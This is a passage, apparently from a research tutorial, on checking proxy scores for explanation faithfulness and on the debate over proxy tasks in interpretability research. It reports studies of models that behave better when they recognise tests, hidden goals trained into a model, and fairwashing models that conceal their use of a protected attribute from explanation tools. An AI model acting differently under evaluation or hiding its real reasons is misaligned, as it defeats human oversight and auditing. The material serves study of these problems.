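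The very low figures for simulatability are probably due to ties. This score takes only a few values, because the second model is either right or wrong, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A diagnosticity of 0.013 therefore most likely means that the two explanations almost always tied, so it shouldn't be compared with 0.5. Among the other scores, those based on probabilities did better than their yes-or-no versions on every task. For example, when Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.030 on facts with Qwen.

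A defender of the chain-of-thought tests could also reply that, in the main experiments, the researchers had the explanations written to match the edits instead of taking them from the edited models. Filler tokens and early answering measure whether a model uses the text. If a model is given a false explanation as its reasoning and its answer comes to depend on that text, the tests are right to register the dependence. Zaman and Srivastava also tried explanations that Qwen wrote itself, and most scores got worse. That doesn't settle the matter, because on two of the tasks the model's own explanations often failed to mention the edited fact.

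The "known" reason is uncertain in the analogy task. To check whether the edits had worked, the researchers compared how probable the two explanations were under each model, assuming that the faithful one should be more probable. This held for nearly all pairs about single facts. It held for fewer than half of the pairs about analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France", where the edit had to remove the model's information about which city was the capital. CC-SHAP had a diagnosticity of 0.94 on analogies with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen, but neither figure is strong evidence about CC-SHAP if the edits failed.

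### Disturbing a network whose reasons are unknown

Someone evaluating a score on her own network may be unable to plant or edit anything. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) propose a framework called MetaQuantus for this case in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They argue that nobody can establish a score's validity without correct explanations, but that researchers can still study its reliability, meaning whether it behaves consistently.

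MetaQuantus changes either the input or the network's weights and checks for two kinds of failure. A score should barely move under a minor disturbance, and it should move clearly under a disruptive one. With ŷ for the network's output before the change and y′ for the output after it, a disturbance is minor if

‖ŷ − y′‖ ≤ ε

for some small number ε. For a classifier, this means that the predicted label stays the same. The advantage of this definition is that anyone can check it, because it uses the network's output and not the unknown correct explanation.

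A score can meet either requirement and fail the other. A score that gives every explanation 0.5 is resistant to noise, but it also doesn't change after a disruption. A score that returns random numbers changes after a disruption, but it changes just as much after a trivial disturbance.

A score can meet both requirements and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose someone scored every explanation by the network's confidence in its prediction. This score would be stable under slight noise and would usually change if the weights were scrambled, but it doesn't depend on the explanation. The first requirement can also be too strict, because a label can stay the same while the reason for it changes, as in the two copies of the model that deny that Rihanna is a singer. If a disturbance changes the reason but not the label, a change in the faithfulness score may be correct.

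Hedström and colleagues also caution that even when an experimenter has planted a reason and knows which inputs carry the label, the network may decide in some other way. They add that only perfect knowledge of the network would give truly correct explanations. On this view, the planted-word experiments are also indirect evidence. But they check whether the network relies on the planted word, so much less doubt remains than for a network about which nothing is known.

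### Random explanations and untrained networks

A negative control is an explanation known to be worthless, which a valid proxy has to score low. Random importance scores are the simplest kind. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, used them to calibrate a test of SHAP and LIME on models that predict house prices in California and the quality of red wines. For each prediction they shifted one input at a time and correlated the change in the output with the importance that the explanation had given that input. Averaged over the models, the rank correlations were:

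| Explanation | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.626 | 0.290 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.313 |
| Random scores | about 0 | about 0 |

Both methods are clearly better than random scores, but between 26% and 33% of the inputs they ranked as unimportant still shifted the prediction or the explanation beyond a set tolerance. The test also can't independently validate deletion scores, because both rely on the assumption that changing an important input should change the output.

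The models in this study were all about equally accurate, which allowed a second comparison. SHAP ranked different inputs as most important in 10% to 12% of the pairs of models. If the models really differed in this way, each should react more strongly than the other to the input named in its own explanation. This did not hold for 76% of those pairs for house prices and 66% for wine. Spieker and colleagues suspect that such differences often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

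The other kind of control replaces the network. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same problem. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained BERT network with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether the sentence was positive, and a probe predicted sentiment from the activations better than chance.

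Méloux and colleagues collect similar reports about other methods. Importance maps for images can look just as sensible after someone randomises the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into components that people can often name, find apparently meaningful components in random networks too. As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues run the same analysis on the trained network and on randomised copies, and accept a finding only if the trained network's result differs clearly from the copies' results, a requirement they call "a very low bar". For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

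The comparison with the salmon only partly holds. A dead fish carries no information about the photographs, so the finding was due to chance. A random network does carry information about its input, because different words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with praise. The probe's success may be real, but it comes from information in the sentences, not from anything the network learned. Similarly, the text-only baseline in the section on activations could answer questions without any activations.

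For the same reason, a high faithfulness score on an untrained network isn't necessarily an error. The network still computes its output from the input, and some words affect that output more than others. An attribution method that marks those words is faithful, even though the computation is useless, and a deletion test should give it a high score. The control is decisive only against the stronger claim that the explanation reveals something the network learned in training. Even the best-known version of this control, which compares importance maps before and after the weights are randomised, is disputed. Hedström and colleagues cite four papers that found factors that distort its results.

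### When scores disagree about a fully known network

Faithfulness scores can contradict one another, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency did in the first section. In an example from Hedström and colleagues, the plain gradient ranked first of three methods on one score and last on another, for the same network. Sometimes we can't tell which score is right even when we know the network's reasons.

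Suppose the film network's whole computation is known. Its confidence in "positive" starts at 0.3. It rises by 0.4 if the review contains "superb" or "brilliant", with no extra credit for both, and by 0.2 if it contains "smiling". A review with all three words gets 0.9. Two explanations that each mark one word then score as follows:

| Marked word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
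| "superb" | 0 | −0.2 |
| "smiling" | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Comprehensiveness ranks "smiling" first, because "brilliant" makes up for the loss of "superb". Sufficiency ranks "superb" first, because that word alone brings the network's confidence to 0.7. The rankings differ even though we know exactly how the network works and both scores were measured correctly.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can also occur between each of these scores and a third, infidelity. Infidelity tests whether the importance scores predict how the output changes. With φ for the importance scores, I for a randomly drawn change to the input x and s for the network's confidence, it is

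E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

and lower is better. In the example, if every change removes a single word, the perfect importance scores are 0 for "superb", 0 for "brilliant" and 0.2 for "smiling". If the test always removes the two words of praise together, scores of 0.2 for all three are perfect. The formula and the network are the same in both cases, and only the choice of changes differs.

Shanklin and colleagues describe each faithfulness score by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the responses into one number. A reliability test like MetaQuantus can't show whether these choices are appropriate, because a score may consistently measure the wrong thing. They use refused loans as an example of how an explanation's use can guide the choices. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan has to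 tell the applicant its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons and concluded that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

### AXE, a score without a known answer

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) reject both of the usual ways to score importance explanations for data in tables. One of these, comparison with a supposedly correct explanation, is often too coarse. For a linear model with two inputs, researchers commonly treat the model's weights as the correct explanation and check whether the importance scores have the same order and signs. This check doesn't distinguish a model with weights 0.99 and 0.01 from one with weights 0.99 and 0.98, although the second input barely matters in one model and matters almost as much as the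 first input in the other. Precision on planted words has the same limitation because it ignores the size of the importance scores.

They object that sensitivity scores, which measure the effect of changing an input, may repeat the assumptions of the method under test. With a suitable choice of changes, such a score can be made to agree exactly with LIME or SHAP, which makes that method look perfect. The score also depends on how the network behaves on artificial inputs, and they think an explanation of a real case should leave that behaviour out.

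Their own score, AXE, takes the n inputs that the explanation ranks highest for each case in the dataset. It then finds the k other cases most similar on those inputs alone and predicts the network's output from the network's outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of cases in which this prediction is right.

AXE is therefore an information-usefulness test in substance, although its judge is a simple nearest-neighbour rule and not a second neural network. Like EVAL-X, it rewards an explanation for marking inputs from which someone can work out the network's output. It also shares an important strength with EVAL-X, which is that the judge can't learn a code. For each choice of inputs, the neighbours come from the whole dataset, not only from cases where the explanation made that choice.

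It also shares a weakness, because it can give a perfect score to an explanation that leaves out an input the network uses. Take the three coins from the second section, and let the network's output copy coin a if coin c shows heads and coin b otherwise. An explanation that marks only whichever of a and b the output copies gets a perfect AXE score with n = 1, even though it never shows that c determined which coin was copied. The best guess from coin a alone is that the output equals a, and that guess is right whenever the explanation marks a. AXE and deletion tests differ on suppressor variables. In the earlier example of the reviewer's habit, x2 alone would score about 50% on AXE, no better than guessing, while a deletion test gives it substantial credit.

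The main evidence for AXE comes from networks whose reasons are known. In an attack called fairwashing, a developer builds a model that decides by a protected attribute, such as sex, when the input looks like a real person. The model switches to a harmless attribute for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so their explanations name the harmless one. Hsia and colleagues used a similar trick in the wrapper that inflated comprehensiveness. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), reports that AXE detected the false explanations every time. This is a real success, but the case was easy for AXE, because AXE uses the model's outputs only for real cases and the attack works by changing the outputs for artificial ones.

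The follow-up recommends AXE for choosing among models that predict about equally well but may work differently inside. Rawal and colleagues say that AXE can distinguish such models when their predictions differ. But the only information AXE takes from a model is its outputs on the dataset, so a given explanation gets the same score for two models that give the same outputs for every case. AXE therefore could not pass a test like the one with the two copies of the Rihanna model, which give the same answers for different reasons.

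How serious this is depends on the criterion for a good explanation. AXE takes its criterion from user studies in which explanations were useful if they helped people predict a model's output. Suppose a hiring model uses sex, and another input, such as membership of a women's sports club, matches sex in every case. An explanation gets the same AXE score whichever of the two inputs it marks, and a person who only wants to predict the model can use either explanation. But an auditor can't tell from the score whether the model uses sex.

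## Checking a proxy before relying on it

As with AXE, a weakness in a score can be serious for one user and harmless for another, so a check of any proxy has to begin with what the score is for. The procedure below starts with steps that need only pen and paper, and trials with people come only if easier tests haven't ruled out the proxy.

Suppose a film website uses the network from the first section to label reviews. A moderator sees each label beside ten marked words and decides whether to read the review before the label goes online. The site's developer is choosing among eight explanation methods. Trials with moderators are slow, so she wants to pick the method with the highest comprehensiveness.

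### 1. Write down the criterion and the decision

The developer must decide which method to put online, and she wants moderators to catch more wrong labels in the 50 reviews each has time to read per day. Once she has written this down, she can see that comprehensiveness measures how much the network depends on the marked words, not how many wrong labels moderators catch. Methods that score higher on comprehensiveness may also help moderators catch more wrong labels, but she needs evidence that they do. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, later tests of reliability can't make up for a mistake at this step.

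Precise wording also keeps people from claiming more than a test supports. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks into three levels. For a language model that refuses harmful requests, a claim of association is that some pattern in its activations goes along with refusals. A claim about intervention is that changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is that the model would have refused a particular request it answered if the pattern had been different. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

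The developer should give up the proxy at this stage if no score would change her decision. She should also give it up if she can't describe an explanation that would score well but fail the moderators, because she has probably confused the score with the criterion.

### 2. List the ways to score high without meeting the criterion

The developer can ask what else might have produced each high score. A large drop in confidence when the marked words are removed may mean that the verdict depended on those words, or that the network wasn't trained on reviews with gaps in them. A marked word may also be a suppressor, which the network relies on but a moderator can't interpret.

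*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two readings of a neuron that fit the same data equally well. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor", and it chooses the masculine. One neuron seems to drive the choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, then "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit all the examples. Only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences in which a man has another profession can decide between the two readings, whereas more examples of the same kind would fit both.

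It helps if the person writing the list has no stake in the proxy. For instance, researchers who were trying to break the comprehensiveness score built the wrapper that inflated it. A proxy is unsuitable if the list contains a trick that is easier than finding a good explanation, the people being scored have a reason to use it, and no control can expose it. The film developer is comparing methods on her own network, so accidental faults matter more to her than deliberate tricks.

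### 3. Run a negative control for each way

Each item on the list suggests a worthless explanation that would exploit it:

| Proxy | Way to a high score | Control to run |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The network reacts badly to any gap | The same number of random words |
| Accuracy of a jointly trained predictor | The choice of words reveals the verdict | A comma for "positive", a full stop for "negative" |
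| Accuracy after removal and retraining | Compact marks hide whole objects | A random rectangle of the same area |
| Reconstruction of an activation | The description gets the topic right and invents the rest | The same description with false details |
| Answers to questions about an activation | The input text already contains the answer | The text without the activation |
| Decisions by users | Any explanation inspires trust | A placebo in the same format |

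A control has to be worthless by the criterion, however it was produced. The frequency attack from the second section marks words without using the network, but if the network relies on those words, the marks should get a high comprehensiveness score.

Automatic scores for descriptions of a network's parts have a similar problem. One language model describes when a part is active, and another uses that description to predict its activity on new text. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such scores were high even for random structure. As with the untrained networks in the previous section, the descriptions may well be correct, but a high score isn't evidence that the network has learned the concept described.

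Scores for random marks vary, so the developer should generate many sets of them and compare each method's score with the full distribution. A method's margin over random marks is more informative than its raw score. In the ERASER results from the first section, LIME scored well above random marks on film reviews but about level with them on articles about clinical trials. A researcher who found such a small margin should stop using the score for the clinical-trial network, even if it worked well for the film-review network. A proxy fails this check when a worthless explanation scores about as high as the explanations being considered.

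### 4. Run explanations known to be good

The developer also needs explanations that deserve a high score, because a score that was always zero would pass any test that used only worthless explanations. She can get good explanations from networks with a planted shortcut, an edited fact or a computation simple enough to write out in full. For example, she could train a copy of the film network to base its output on an invented mark, then check that the mark gets a higher comprehensiveness score than random words.

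She should then try cases closer to real reviews, including some with redundant words of praise. An explanation that marks only one of these words gets no credit on comprehensiveness. She may still be able to use the proxy. She can test how often real reviews contain such redundancy, and either exclude those reviews or require explanations to mark all the redundant words. But if correct explanations score no higher than worthless ones across ordinary reviews, she should drop the proxy.

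A known case can also be too easy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, had to find it. The searchers received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were the suspicious ones used in training, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Nanda and colleagues admire the experiment but doubt that those solutions would work on a real hidden goal. Sun likewise describes the known answers in recent tests of faithfulness scores as valid under specific protocols. The developer can therefore go on if the proxy succeeds in this step, but has a strong reason to stop if it fails.

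### 5. Measure how well the proxy agrees with the criterion

The developer now has to measure the criterion itself, at least once. In this invented example, she tries all eight methods on moderators and ranks them by the share of wrong labels caught:

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by comprehensiveness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank by wrong labels caught | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

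With d for the difference between a method's two ranks and n for the number of methods, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This looks like strong agreement, but eight methods are a small sample. An approximate 95% interval comes from converting the correlation to another scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) ≈ 1.06

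On that scale the interval is 1.06 ± 1.96/√(8 − 3), or 0.18 to 1.94, which converts back to correlations of 0.18 to 0.96. So the data are compatible with anything from a nearly useless proxy to a nearly perfect one. Testing each method on more reviews would make the ranks more certain, but the sample would still be only eight methods. She would need about 32 methods, with the same correlation, to raise the lower end of the correlation interval above 0.6.

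Even a correlation of exactly 0.79 might not help her, because she wants to pick the best method, not rank all eight. Among the top four, A to D, the correlation is 0.6, which a random order would match or exceed about 21% of the time (5 of the 24 possible orders). Among the bottom four, it is −0.4. The overall correlation is high mostly because comprehensiveness separates the better half from the worse half. A proxy that separated the halves but ordered the methods within each at random would average 0.76.

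A high correlation can therefore come mostly from the bad methods in a comparison. In this example comprehensiveness ranks A first, although moderators do better with B. The ranks don't show how much better. If moderators catch 70% of the wrong labels with A and 71% with B, choosing A does no real harm, but it does if they catch only 60% with A. The developer should directly measure how much worse moderators do with the proxy's top-ranked method than with the best one. On these data, she could use comprehensiveness to discard E to H, then test the rest with moderators to choose between them. If the proxy couldn't even separate the better half of the methods from the worse half, or if moderators did much worse with its top-ranked method than with the best one, she should stop using it for this choice.

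A researcher also has to be careful if she chose the proxy by trying several. With eight methods, a worthless score correlates at 0.64 or higher about 5% of the time. If she tries 20 unrelated worthless scores and keeps the best, the chance that at least one reaches that level is over 60%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) addresses the same problem in predicting how well language models will do on a task without running the full test. If researchers select a proxy on a single task, they can't tell whether it generalises or just happens to fit that task. They can check by choosing the proxy on some tasks and testing it on others. A proxy chosen this way reached a rank correlation of 0.91 across models from six families, on a benchmark that wasn't used in the fitting.

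Researchers who judge explanations by their faithfulness can check a proxy only on networks whose reasons for their outputs are already known, and their results may not apply to other networks.

### 6. Optimise the proxy and see whether the criterion follows

The correlation in step 5 comes from methods that nobody had tuned to the score. It can change once people choose or train methods for a high score. This is Goodhart's law, mentioned in connection with leaderboards in the section on trials with people.

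A simple model shows how it works. Let a method's score be Q + E, where Q is the quality of its explanations and E stands for everything else that raises the score. If the two vary independently, with standard deviations s_Q and s_E, the correlation between score and quality is

s_Q / √(s_Q² + s_E²)

Suppose quality (Q) varies a lot among the existing methods (s_Q = 2) and the rest of the score (E) varies only a little (s_E = 1). The correlation between score and quality is then 0.89. After a few years of competition for the highest score, the surviving methods may have similar quality (s_Q = 0.5) but differ in how well they exploit the score (s_E = 2). The correlation is then 0.24, although the formula for the score hasn't changed. This can happen without cheating, because a developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best score selects for E as well as for Q.

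To test for this, the developer can tune one method to comprehensiveness in stages and measure at each stage how many wrong labels moderators catch. Optimising the score is safe while both the score and the number of catches rise. If the number of catches levels off, further tuning is wasted effort, and if it falls, she should go back to an earlier stage and stop tuning. Under this rule, the MATS experiment on activation descriptions would have ended at its first measurement, because the share of true claims fell while reconstruction improved. A proxy that fails this test may still be good enough for explanations that nobody has tuned to it.

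Sun, Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), using the written reasoning of three open language models with four to eight billion parameters. Each model wrote several chains of thought for each question. The researchers used one faithfulness score to pick the best and the worst of them, and trained the model further towards the best. They then checked whether other faithfulness scores had risen too.

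Four of the scores were the tests from the previous section that disturb the reasoning text. Training for one of these raised another of the four in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no systematic effect, about 36 of each 72 would be expected. Improvements carried over more often between different kinds of score. Training for one of the four also raised a score based on making the model unlearn the facts behind a reasoning step and checking whether its answer changes. It did so in 40 of 48 comparisons, though the gains were small. On the science questions, training for even the most effective of the four raised the unlearning score by an average of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training for the unlearning score improved the other five scores (the four based on disturbed text and CC-SHAP) in 47 of 55 comparisons.

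Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning score is safer to optimise and that the scores based on disturbed text measure different properties. Both conclusions fit the data. But the experiment only compares proxies with other proxies, and two scores can rise together because they share a flaw. Poor transfer is more informative because it means at least one of the two scores misses something the other measures.

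### 7. State where the result holds and when to repeat it

A successful check covers only the conditions under which it was run. For the film website, these include one version of the network, reviews of a certain length, ten marked words, one way of removing words, and moderators with a certain amount of experience. Lee and colleagues describe a result that a change of text was enough to undo. Researchers had found a feature linked to refusals in a model's activations on chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

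The scoring procedure also belongs on the list. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that, for the automatic scores for parts of a network mentioned in step 3, choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variance of the results. Two laboratories can report different scores for the same part because they set up the test differently. Sun recommends that researchers spend less effort looking for one universal score and more on establishing what each score measures, where it fails and when it is appropriate.

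The developer should repeat the check whenever one of the listed conditions changes, and once people begin to optimise the score. Some changes go unnoticed, so she should also measure the criterion regularly. For example, she might have moderators work through 200 wrong labels each month. If they usually catch 70%, a fall of up to about nine percentage points between two months could be due to chance. A larger fall would be a reason to stop using the proxy until she has found the cause. She should set that limit in advance, because a bad month is easy to explain away.

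### Should proxies steer research?

The film developer can measure her criterion when she needs to, but researchers who want to make future AI systems safe can't measure theirs, and they disagree about how far proxies should guide their work. Nanda and colleagues argued in their December 2025 essay that researchers who study the inside of networks should measure their progress on what the essay calls proxy tasks. Each task should give objective feedback and track a "North Star", a larger goal that nobody can test directly.

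Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of harmful behaviour in tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The proxy task is to suppress the effect in a current model, and the larger goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested.

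The essay criticizes other proxies. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately a few of their components could reconstruct an activation. The team improved this score but couldn't say what a given error implied about the method's usefulness. They learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on these components would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. Both tests are proxies, but the classifier test is closer to something people want. The essay therefore advises choosing a proxy closer to the real goal, which fits the earlier evidence that a high reconstruction score can go with mostly false descriptions.

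Nanda and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law applies to their own tasks. For example, a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception. They advise researchers to ask whether success on the task would convince them they were closer to the goal, to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, to test on different data, and to replace a task that no longer tracks its goal. They apply this to the Sonnet audit, where the direction the auditors subtracted might contain concepts related to bad behaviour. If so, the subtraction could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. They don't believe this happened but consider it an important alternative to check.

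These safeguards don't include a schedule, a threshold or a person responsible. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2026), a review that broadly supports the essay, warns that the more people optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from its goal. The drift is hard to notice because a team whose results keep improving has little reason to look for it, so there is reason to set the dates and limits of step 7 beforehand.

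Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), objects that this kind of research is judged by two standards, understanding and measurable improvement, and that the second tends to displace the first. Methods that use a network's internals require more resources than simple ones but have to beat them on the same measure, so the work that succeeds may not help anyone understand how the network operates. His example is Anthropic's activation descriptions, which he thinks could fail by both standards. The worry is reasonable, but the example is weaker than he suggests, since the descriptions did help an auditing agent find a hidden motive.

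*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal reply from a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the attempt to understand networks completely. It argues that someone who fixes a program by changing settings at random until it works can't know when it will break again, and that the same is true of a safety method that works for unknown reasons. This approach also needs proxies. The essay proposes replacing a network's activations with ones simulated from an explanation and checking whether the network still performs well. It reports that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones and replace them as flaws appear. The two essays therefore differ more over which proxies to use and how much effort to put into understanding than over whether to measure progress.

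Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the larger goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. They propose using causal inference, the theory of when data can establish causes, to work out which explanations a test has ruled out. Suppose that in all the available texts the sentiment changes whenever the topic does. No method can then tell the two apart using these texts, and a classifier that seems to detect sentiment may fail on a new topic. Causal inference predicts this failure and shows the remedy, which is to collect texts where one changes without the other. Joshi and colleagues explain the disappointing performance of classifiers built on sparse autoencoders in the same way.

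That makes step 2 more systematic by giving a rule for finding rival explanations. But the guarantees depend on assumptions about the data that are hard to verify for a large language model, and Joshi and colleagues concede that the strongest guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. They argue for a research programme but don't show that the theory would have predicted proxy failures before experiments revealed them.

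In reply to sceptics, the Google DeepMind team argues that research with feedback makes faster progress for the same effort, and compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark". A reader's comment on the team's essay objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would change the world. This is a good argument against demanding a practical use from every project, but not against feedback, because the essay accepts any prediction that could turn out false as a proxy task for understanding. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Newton's mechanics also made many predictions that people could check.

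Feedback from a proxy can still be wrong. When the goal concerns models that don't exist yet, nobody can measure the agreement in step 5. Researchers can only test whether a proxy that worked on one generation of models still works on the next. They get one more comparison with each new generation, and by then they may already have relied on the proxy.
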